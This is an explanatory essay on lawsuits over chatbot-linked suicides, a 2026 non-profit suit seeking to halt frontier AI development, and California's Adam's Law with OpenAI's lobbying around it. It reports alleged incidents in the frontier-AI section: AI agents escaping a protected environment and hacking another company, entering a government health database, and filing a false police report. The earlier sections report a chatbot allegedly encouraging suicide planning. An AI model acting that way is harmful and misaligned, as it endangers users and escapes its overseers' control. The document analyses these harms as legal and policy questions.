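Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). California has since named a law after Adam.

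The Raines' *Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, most of them based on product liability or negligence. Strict product liability makes a company pay for injuries from a defective product even if the company was careful. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning. To prove negligence, the family must show that the company failed to take reasonable care.

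One alleged defect is that ChatGPT continued conversations about self-harm instead of ending them. OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in these conversations, according to the allegations reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). A jury would have to compare the deaths that a cut-off might prevent with the harm of abandoning a distressed person mid-conversation. That harm could be serious, but OpenAI had other options, such as having the chatbot refuse a dangerous request and keep urging the user to get help.

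### Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech

Product liability law developed around objects such as cars and machines, and courts have hesitated to extend it to words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had become seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them.

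Character Technologies defended itself on First Amendment free speech grounds. It compared its chatbot to songs and games that other parents had unsuccessfully blamed for suicides. It also argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words, whether or not a person wrote them.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims continue. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations.

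The distinction between design and content works well for age checks, because a company can ask for proof of age without suppressing any idea. It is harder to apply to affectionate messages that keep a lonely teenager talking, because the messages are both design and content.

The company had a serious argument about its users. Someone may ask a chatbot about suicide because he is writing a novel or is worried about a friend, and a company that had to pay for harmful words might make its chatbot refuse to discuss the subject at all. That is a reason to be careful about which claims succeed, but it doesn't show that the First Amendment should block every claim about how the company designed its app.

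Conway's ruling was a preliminary decision by one trial judge, so other courts don't have to follow it. Because Garcia's case settled, no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. It fits chatbots poorly, because the company's own model writes the answers.

### What caused the death

OpenAI answered the Raines' suit in November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's rules against minors using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and against bypassing its safeguards.

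The long history is relevant but does not settle the case, because the Raines need to show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor, not the only cause. The parental consent rule is a weaker defence, since a company that knows teenagers use its product can expect some to ignore the rules. To weigh the referrals, a jury would need to read what ChatGPT wrote between them.

Statistics alone might not decide a case like this, even if researchers had them. Suppose heavy chatbot use raised the risk of suicide by half. Out of every 150 suicides among heavy users, 100 would have happened anyway and 50 would be due to the chatbot. The chance that the chatbot caused any one of the 150 deaths would be one in three, and a civil court normally requires proof that causation is more likely than not. The same calculation gives about 91% for salicylates and Reye's syndrome, based on the Ohio study's estimate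 that salicylates multiplied the risk by 11.3. Chat logs can strengthen an individual case because they show what the chatbot wrote to that person.

### Who represents the families

A non-profit and a private law firm worked together in each case. The Tech Justice Law Project, a non-profit that brings cases over harm from technology, represents the Raines with Edelson PC. In Garcia's case, it worked with the Social Media Victims Law Center, which is a private firm despite its name.

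Private injury firms in the United States usually take a share of whatever the client wins and nothing if the client loses. This lets a family without money sue a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but it also determines which cases a firm can afford to take. Suppose a case costs $2 million to prepare, the firm has an even chance of winning, and it would get a third of the award. The award would have to be at least $12 million for the firm to break even on average. A jury might award that much for the death of a child, but not to a woman denied one job interview by a biased hiring program.

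A non-profit can take a case with little money at stake if its donors will pay for it, and it can seek a ruling that will help other people. But once it represents a family, the family decides whether to settle, even if the lawyers would prefer to seek a precedent.

In November 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits against OpenAI, four over suicides and three over delusions. One of the plaintiffs is Allan Brooks, the Human Line moderator.

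### Company records and secret settlements

Much of the evidence the Raines made public came from Adam's ChatGPT account. They allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. In October 2025 they amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice loosened its rules on conversations about suicide in the year before he died. They based this partly on rules the company had published.

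These records suggest what OpenAI's systems could detect. To learn what its staff knew, the family needs discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents. OpenAI's internal documents could show whether employees had warned about long conversations, what tests had found, and how many other users had talked to ChatGPT in the same way. Outside researchers who study chatbot delusions cannot demand these documents.

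Company records can also support the defence. Character Technologies told reporters that Sewell had edited some of the chatbot's messages. A family can't easily check such a claim from the finished conversation, but the company should be able to tell from its logs who wrote what.

Discovery can be painful for the families too. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of the people who attended Adam's memorial.

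Documents from discovery often remain confidential until someone uses them in open court, and a settlement can keep them confidential permanently. On 7 January 2026 the parties in Garcia's case told the court that they had agreed to settle. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or ask to reopen the case. That period ended in April.

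The public therefore doesn't know how much the companies paid, whether they promised to change the app, or what their internal documents contain. No jury decided whether the app contributed to Sewell's death. Other families can cite Conway's ruling, but they will have to obtain the evidence themselves.

A parent may have good reasons to accept such terms, including privacy and avoiding a trial about a child's death. About a week after the settlement became public, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Character.AI announced that they would work together on young people's safety. That could be useful, but outsiders can't tell whether the company has to follow the law firm's recommendations.

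A settlement can require a company to publish internal documents. In 2021 the consulting firm McKinsey agreed to publish documents about its work advising opioid makers as part of a settlement with American states. State attorneys general are better placed than one family's lawyers to insist on publication, because they act for the public.

### The ChatGPT cases in 2026

The Raines' case is still going. On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped it with other ChatGPT suits so that one judge could handle their shared legal questions and discovery. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases and reports that one plaintiffs' lawyer objected. The cases came from San Francisco, Los Angeles, San Diego and Alameda counties (Superior Court of California, 2026). They then had to wait for a trial judge (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful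 death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026).

By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. Grouping the cases saves the families from fighting separately over the same documents, but a family whose case is ready may have to wait for the others.

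Some related suits are in federal court, including one over the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A separate state case concerns her death. In April a federal judge refused to pause the federal case because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything in it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

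### Changes to the chatbots

Both companies changed their products after the families sued. The table lists the main changes and the evidence that connects them to the suits.

| Date | Change | Connection to a suit |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Character.AI announces new protections for minors and describes a pop-up with a suicide prevention line | Same day as Garcia's suit; timing only |
| 12 December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for under-18s and plans parental controls | Days after two Texas families sued; timing only |
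| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI publishes a list of safeguards it wants to improve | Same day as the Raines' suit; OpenAI cites recent "heartbreaking cases" without naming the family |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | About a month after the suit; timing only |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI's deadline for ending open-ended chats for under-18s | The company cites questions from regulators and press reports |
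| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages on ChatGPT | Announced the day Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified in the Senate; timing only |

The suits probably had some influence, because the first announcements came so quickly. But a company can't build parental controls in a day, so some of the work must have begun earlier. Journalists, regulators and senators were also pressing the companies, and the lawsuits gave them much of their material. Discovery also matters because internal emails could show whether a safety team had already proposed a feature and whether a suit led the company to approve it.

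Most of these changes protect minors. They do little for adults, who are also among the people whose deaths led to the ChatGPT suits.

### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a state court in San Francisco. The plaintiffs were the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative, The Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, which had sued over aspirin in 1982.

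They want two orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026):

1. The companies must not develop or deploy AI systems more capable than their most capable ones on the day of the complaint.
2. They must not let AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful" and "unfair" business practices. A practice can be unlawful under this statute because it breaks another law, so private plaintiffs can use the statute to enforce rules they might not be able to enforce directly. Under the statute, a court can order a company to stop the practice or return money, but it can't award damages.

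The non-profits describe five practices as unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves
- trying to build artificial general intelligence, which would match or exceed people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence
- deploying powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
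- deploying models that may get out of their developers' control

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of the community. No statute forbids a company to develop artificial general intelligence, so their case depends heavily on the nuisance argument, which is much easier to apply to hacking.

The non-profits begin with past incidents. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) states that in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked into another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not discover this for days. In other incidents, agents got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

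The non-profits then quote the companies' own warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Two days before the suit, Anthropic told investors that an AI catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

The companies had not filed a response by 13 November, and no judge had ruled. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving the complaint to respond, so no response was due by early December.

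The suit doesn't ask for any money that its lawyers could take a share of. California courts can order defendants to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees in cases that benefit the public, but only if the plaintiffs win. The legal team includes a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and private firms. The lead lawyer, former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin, has brought a separate suit against OpenAI that does seek damages, according to Explore New Jersey's *Former New Jersey Attorney General Matt Platkin Takes OpenAI to Court*.

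### Whether the non-profits can sue

Anyone could once sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. Some lawyers used this to demand settlements from small businesses that had harmed nobody. In 2004 voters changed the law, and private plaintiffs must now have lost money or property because of the practice they are suing over.

The non-profits say they had to take resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI (ABC News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court accepted a loss of this kind as grounds to sue. The association believed an Aetna policy punished doctors for referring patients outside the insurer's network. Its staff spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy, advising doctors and contacting regulators. The court held that this time could count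 as lost money or property, because the association paid for it and could have used it for something else. But the association could not count time spent preparing the lawsuit.

Federal courts are stricter. In the mifepristone case, *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that the money the medical associations had spent on research and campaigning did not count as an injury. It contrasted this with an earlier case in which a property company had lied about vacant flats to people working with a housing group, directly interfering with the group's counselling service for people looking for homes. A group suing in federal court needs an injury more like that one.

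The California Medical Association might have lost under the federal rule, since much of its work was research and advice. But California's courts don't have to follow federal standing rules, so the non-profits had good reason to sue in state court under state law. If the companies moved the case to federal court and that court found no standing, it would normally have to send the case back to state court.

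The Aetna decision doesn't guarantee that the non-profits can sue. They must show that they spent the money because of the practices they challenge, and not just because they are worried about AI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund says it moved resources from other work, so it may have the clearest claim. The Alliance for Secure AI was set up to work on AI, so it will find it harder to show that AI drew it away from other work. One plaintiff with a sufficient loss should be enough for the case to proceed.

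Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under a consumer protection law that the state's attorney general may enforce in the public interest. In September, the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

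Only timing links the pause to Florida's request, which was still pending in November, so the pause may have been a response to the July hacking or to other pressure. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued OpenAI in October, in suits with long identical passages. The states want the courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

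### Proving a catastrophe in advance

The non-profits don't need to wait for a disaster, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a court stop a practice that a company only proposes to engage in. The companies openly say they intend to build more capable models, so the dispute is over whether those models will do enough harm to make building them unlawful.

Courts are not well suited to small chances of enormous harm. Suppose a new model has one chance in 10,000 of causing a million deaths. The expected toll is 100 deaths, and a safety regulator with the right powers could reasonably refuse to approve the model. But a judge who asks whether the harm is likely will find a 99.99% chance that it won't happen.

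The non-profits can answer that the companies' own estimates are far higher than one in 10,000. A court can treat a chief executive's statement as evidence against his own company, and Anthropic can't easily call the danger speculative after warning its investors about it. But Amodei's 25% estimate covers the whole future of AI, from any developer. It doesn't show how much of the risk comes from Anthropic's next model, and it is much weaker evidence against Meta.

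In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) considers the evidence of present safety problems strong but the case for this particular order much harder to make. He points out that people also use aircraft and drugs whose behavior they cannot fully predict. The comparison only partly helps the companies, because regulators must approve aircraft and drugs before companies can sell them, and no American regulator has that power over AI models.

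### Supervising an order

A judge who granted the first order would have to decide what "more capable" means. A new model might be better at chemistry than the old one and worse at law. A company might also make an existing model cheaper, or give it better tools, without training a new one. The second order would raise similar problems. AI already writes much of the companies' code, and someone would have to decide when it was working "autonomously".

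Courts have supervised technology companies before. After the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, a committee of three experts with access to the company's source code spent years monitoring its compliance with terms it had negotiated with the government. A judge in San Francisco could appoint similar experts, but they would have to work out the limits of a whole technology rather than enforce agreed terms, and five companies would dispute their measurements.

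California judges can also refuse an order under the Unfair Competition Law if it would require them to decide complex economic policy or be too burdensome to monitor. They do this mainly when a legislature or an agency could handle the problem better. The companies are likely to argue that Congress should decide whether the country slows down AI, especially since an order from a San Francisco court would not bind their Chinese competitors. The headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* suggests that lawyers were already sceptical of such suits before the non-profits filed theirs.

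The non-profits can reply, with good reason, that courts issue injunctions because money can't repair some injuries, and that if the companies are right about the worst outcomes, nobody would be left to compensate. Congress is considering bills but has not passed one, and because no regulator exists, a judge who defers to one is in practice leaving the decision to the companies.

Still, that is a better argument for some kind of court action than for a freeze. The incidents in the complaint show that companies failed to contain their agents and were slow to notice. A judge could respond by ordering them to keep agents off the internet during hacking tests and to let outside experts check that they comply. The non-profits could prove the need for such an order with events that have already happened. But it would not stop the companies from building more capable systems, which the non-profits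 sued to prevent.

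## OpenAI's funding of a child-safety coalition, and California's chatbot law

While defending itself against the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI tried to shape the rules for chatbot makers. In January 2026 it joined Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, in proposing a California ballot measure on children and AI. It also funded a coalition of child-safety groups, some of which did not know where the money came from. In September California enacted a different law, named after Adam Raine, which OpenAI also supported.

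### A veto and two ballot measures

In 2025 Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, a bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. Companion chatbots can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October. In his veto message, reproduced in a bill analysis by the California Legislature, he called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but objected to effectively banning the technology for minors. He promised to work on another bill in 2026, and had already signed a milder one, SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to have a suicide-prevention protocol.

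About a week after the veto, Common Sense Media filed a ballot measure that reused much of the bill's wording, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. Californians can pass a law this way without the governor's approval. OpenAI filed a rival measure on 5 December, and whichever got more votes would cancel the other (Ballotpedia, 2025). OpenAI's version largely repeated SB 243, according to CalMatters. If it had won, it would have changed little except to defeat the stricter measure.

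OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their measures on 9 January 2026. In its announcement, Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the combined text, although the partners filed it as an amendment to OpenAI's measure. OpenAI pledged at least $10 million to promote the combined measure.

### Four protections in three texts

The table compares the first measure with the merged *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) and the signed law, known as Adam's Law. It uses the Legislative Analyst's Office's summary of the first measure, *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025), and the text of the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

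| | First measure | Merged measure | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families' right to sue | Three times their losses, or $5,000 per violation if that is more | None for the new duties | Actual losses and legal fees, for some duties |
| Harm | "Actual harm", including serious injury or death | Significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence | Physical, financial and severe psychological harm, privacy intrusion, discrimination |
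| Age checks | None in the state's summary | Company estimates ages or uses another age signal | State's age-signal system, or child protections for everyone |
| Audits | State-certified auditors; public summaries | Yearly; full reports to the attorney general | By 2029, then every two years; summaries to the attorney general and public |

Suppose a company breaks the rules and a child's family loses $100,000 as a result. Under the first measure, the family could have sought at least $300,000. Under the merged measure, only the attorney general could have enforced the new duties, and any fines would have gone to the state, though the family could still have sued under SB 243 or other state law. Adam's Law lets the family seek the $100,000 plus legal fees, which could make smaller cases worthwhile for private injury firms.

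Under Adam's Law, only a child, or a parent acting for the child, can sue, and only over duties such as crisis support, default settings and preventing harmful messages, not over age checks or audits. The law also bars private suits under the Unfair Competition Law, which Public Citizen and three other non-profits used against the AI developers in November. An advocacy organization that discovers a violation can therefore take it to a prosecutor but can't sue over it under the Unfair Competition Law.

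The definition of harm determines which risks a company must assess and reduce. Suppose a 15-year-old becomes so attached to a chatbot that she stops going to school. The merged measure's definition would have left her out because she has no physical injury, though other clauses dealt with emotional dependence. Adam's Law covers severe psychological harm if it is foreseeable "to a reasonable child". That wording may cause trouble because a company could argue that a child who was already ill reacted unusually.

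For age checks, the law relies on a system that starts in January 2027, in which app stores and operating systems give an app the user's approximate age. Eichen and Leong (2026), of the law firm ZwillGen, explain in *Adam's Law* that a company can instead apply the child protections to everyone. The merged measure would have let companies use their own age estimates instead of the state's system.

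The measure OpenAI backed had stricter audit rules than Adam's Law. It required an audit every year, told the attorney general to write standards for auditors, and let researchers apply for anonymized results. Under Adam's Law, the attorney general receives only a summary and can demand the full report "for cause". An earlier version of the bill also included the auditing standards and access for researchers, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Newsom also signed a separate law on independent audits. That law may supply some of the missing standards.

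### Who paid for the coalition

The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition was a political committee set up to promote the merged measure. The San Francisco Standard found that OpenAI was its only funder, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. Three OpenAI lawyers formed the committee on 8 January, according to the software company Mysterium VPN's summary of the Standard's investigation.

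OpenAI did disclose its role to the state. The committee's registered name in OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), an official form filed that month, includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". But the coalition's homepage and membership page didn't mention the company, and emails to child-safety groups in February described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense". A group could have found the connection in the state's records, but few people check those before answering an email.

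In March the coalition asked groups to endorse a list of priorities that the Standard called "vague but fairly uncontroversial". At least two groups withdrew when they learned about OpenAI's funding, according to Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. One non-profit leader told the Standard that it was "a very grimy feeling" and that the emails were "pretty misleading". An NBC Bay Area story, summarized in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, reported that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition, as though the coalition had existed without it.

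In 1982, aspirin makers funded a doctors' committee that opposed a safety warning. OpenAI's coalition was similar, but it asked for safety rules that most of its members probably wanted anyway. Failing to disclose OpenAI's involvement was still a serious omission, because legislators would reasonably have taken a list of child-safety groups as independent support, and groups that didn't know OpenAI was involved could not decide whether to lend it their names.

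Gizmodo also suggests a personal motive, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, heads another company that offers age verification. That is weak evidence of a motive, because the merged measure let chatbot makers estimate ages themselves or accept a signal from an app store. They would not have needed to buy anything from his company.

### The groups that stayed out

On 4 February, leaders of eight groups, including Mothers Against Media Addiction, Children Now and Tech Oversight California, wrote to the legislators who chaired the relevant committees (Bennett, Haworth et al., 2026). They objected to the measure's narrow definition of harm, the lack of a right to sue over the new duties, the option to bypass the state's age-check system and the two-thirds majority the Legislature would need to change the measure.

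Most of these objections were sound, but a few went too far. Bennett and colleagues wrote that the measure appeared to prevent class actions under any law over harm to children. A company might have argued that the clause they cited excluded class actions, but its text merely preserves individual suits. They also thought OpenAI would probably escape the privacy rules as a non-profit, although its commercial business was a limited liability company part-owned by Microsoft.

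The two-thirds rule was a real problem, but perhaps a smaller one than it seemed. The measure would have created an ordinary statute, although Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243 and later Adam's Law, believed it would amend the state constitution, and CalMatters reported the same. Legislators could have amended the statute without another public vote if two-thirds of each house agreed and the changes furthered the measure's purposes. Adam's Law passed by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, well over two-thirds. But OpenAI supported that bill by then, and a bill it opposed might have won fewer votes. Companies could also have gone to court over whether an amendment furthered the measure's purposes.

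After Common Sense Media met its critics in February, the partners put the measure on hold and turned to the Legislature. In March a larger group of organizations asked OpenAI to withdraw it completely. "A company with this record does not get to write the rules," they wrote in a letter quoted by the privacy group EPIC (2026). On 26 March Common Sense Media endorsed the legislators' bills in its *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids from Unsafe AI* (2026). By April these bills included a right for families to sue, according to the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026), one of their authors.

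The final law addressed several of the critics' objections. It has a broader definition of harm, a limited right to sue and no two-thirds rule, and it gives priority to the state's age signal. The letter probably helped, since it identified the clauses its writers wanted changed and they sent it to the people who would handle the bills. But legislators also had their own reasons. Padilla and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the author of AB 1064, had insisted in January that the Legislature should stay involved. The California Chamber of Commerce, which wanted a weaker bill, also preferred legislation to a ballot measure (California Chamber of Commerce, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, 2026).

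The independent groups also disagreed with one another. According to another analysis by the California Legislature, when the bill reached its first Senate committee, the youth-led group Encode supported it, while the Children's Advocacy Institute, whose senior counsel had signed the February letter, opposed it.

### Whether a deal would have been faster

Jim Steyer, the founder and head of Common Sense Media, defended the merger as strategic. He told KQED that he would use whatever combination of methods got child-safety rules enacted. The governor had just vetoed his group's bill, and the group faced a rival measure from a company that could afford a large campaign. In 2020, gig-work companies such as Uber had spent $200 million on a California ballot measure and won.

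His argument is stronger than the critics allowed. Suppose the first measure had a 40% chance of beating OpenAI's, and the merged one had an 80% chance of passing. The merger would be worthwhile if the merged measure protected children at least half as well as the first. Common Sense Media could also use the threat of a public vote to make legislators act. The partners planned to try the Legislature first and keep the ballot in reserve, according to Government Technology's *Statewide AI Safety Measure Emerges for California Youth*. The threat of a vote may have helped produce Adam's Law.

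But the group had another option, because Newsom had promised to work on a new bill. John Bennett, whose organization helped circulate the February letter, said that campaigners usually start with an extremely strong proposal and then negotiate (LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*). Common Sense Media instead gave up much of its proposal before public negotiations began. For example, it dropped a ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk, even though its announcement called companion chatbots unsafe for anyone under 18.

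The merged measure would have brought protection only slightly sooner than Adam's Law. Its main duties would have started 180 days after enactment, so if voters had approved it in November 2026, they would have taken effect in about May or June 2027. Most of the duties in Adam's Law start on 1 July 2027. The law may leave a gap before then, because it removes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, apparently from January. The general duty to have a suicide-prevention protocol remains.

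OpenAI had a different reason for the partnership. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust was important for the company's "societal license to be able to operate". The group's independence was therefore part of its value to OpenAI.

### What the companies obtained

OpenAI's policy chief, Ann O'Leary, negotiated with the people who wrote Adam's Law. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part and were "equally involved" (Forlini, 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*). OpenAI had an interest in sharing the responsibility, so the spokesperson's statement isn't independent evidence of how much influence each company had.

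A company that bans users under 18 avoids the law's safeguards and audits, but it must still check users' ages and explain publicly how it does so. Forlini's report that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the law because it bans minors is therefore only partly right. If a child gets past the age check, a prosecutor can sue the company. The child's parents probably can't sue under this law, because their right to sue depends on safeguards that apply only to companies that admit children.

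OpenAI got something it wanted on memory, the feature that lets a chatbot use earlier conversations in later ones. Companies must turn memory off by default for children, and only a parent can turn it on. But companies may leave it on for users aged 16 and 17 if they have controls to stop memory from weakening the safeguards. This exception would have applied to Adam Raine, who was 16. In O'Leary (2026), *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, the company praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses" of the feature. Memory could help a chatbot notice that a teenager is getting worse, as O'Leary argues, but it could also deepen an unhealthy attachment.

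The signed law also benefits smaller companies by exempting those with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from audits until 2032. An industry group had complained to legislators that the bill would burden start-ups, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The revenue threshold is generous for a small-company exemption and probably covers Character Technologies, whose app Sewell Setzer had used. The law also keeps SB 243's exemptions for some voice assistants and video-game chatbots, which Common Sense Media's first measure would have removed. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are also trying to exempt key products from chatbot laws in other states.

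Companies did not get everything they wanted. They must limit children to an hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings, and they must stop their chatbots from expressing romantic interest in a child. If a company learns that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years, which will help families who need them in court.

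When a chatbot detects an imminent threat of self-harm, California's law lets the company connect the child directly to a crisis line instead of alerting the parents. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, writes that companies must alert parents. The crisis-line option could protect a child whose parents are dangerous, but it also means some parents won't learn of the threat in time.

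Adam's parents called the law "a serious and much needed step forward" in a statement that Senator Steve Padilla's office published in *A Victory for Children*.

### The subpoenas and the rivals' money

OpenAI has accused some of its critics of hiding their funders. In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, it sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to several small organizations that had criticized its plan to become more like an ordinary company, including Encode and CANI. O'Leary said OpenAI wanted "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" and whether their backers owned stakes in competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

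The groups denied any ties to Musk or Meta. One of OpenAI's clues was that CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The couple behind the company said they had named it after the street. This shows that some of the suspicions rested on weak evidence, but it doesn't settle who paid for CANI's work.

It is reasonable to ask who funds a group trying to influence the law, and Encode and CANI could answer by publishing their donors' names. But a subpoena is a burdensome way to ask, because a small organization may have to pay lawyers and hand over private correspondence. OpenAI also failed to meet its own standard a few months later. O'Leary, who had defended the subpoenas as a demand for transparency, signed the state filing that named OpenAI as the coalition's sponsor, while the coalition's website and emails did not mention the company.

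OpenAI's rivals do fund AI advocacy. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. In 2015, Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, is a main funder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which makes large grants to AI safety groups. None of this shows that a competitor paid Encode or CANI to oppose OpenAI.

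Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes state AI laws, had raised more than $100 million by the time of The Decoder's report. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally gave it tens of millions, according to Forlini. People connected with OpenAI were therefore paying both to fight state laws and to promote one. These efforts can serve the same purpose if the company would prefer no state law or, failing that, one it helped write.

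### Capture and its limits

OpenAI controlled the coalition from the start, so, like the aspirin makers' committee, it was never independent enough to be captured. But some of the groups that let it use their names didn't know OpenAI was involved, and at least two left when they found out, as independent groups would.

Common Sense Media is harder to judge. It moved towards OpenAI's position in January, when it gave up families' right to sue over the new duties and negotiated without its usual allies. Dependence on OpenAI could explain this, but so could an expectation of losing a vote. The two organizations had announced a partnership on AI guidance for families in January 2024, yet a year later Common Sense Media sponsored a bill that OpenAI's lobbyists opposed.

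Common Sense Media's endorsement of the legislators' bills is better evidence of its independence, since it came five months before OpenAI publicly backed Adam's Law. The $10 million pledge was for promoting the merged measure, and nothing in the coverage indicates that the group received any of it. The group could remove most of the doubt by disclosing any money or services it has received from OpenAI and the terms of their partnership.
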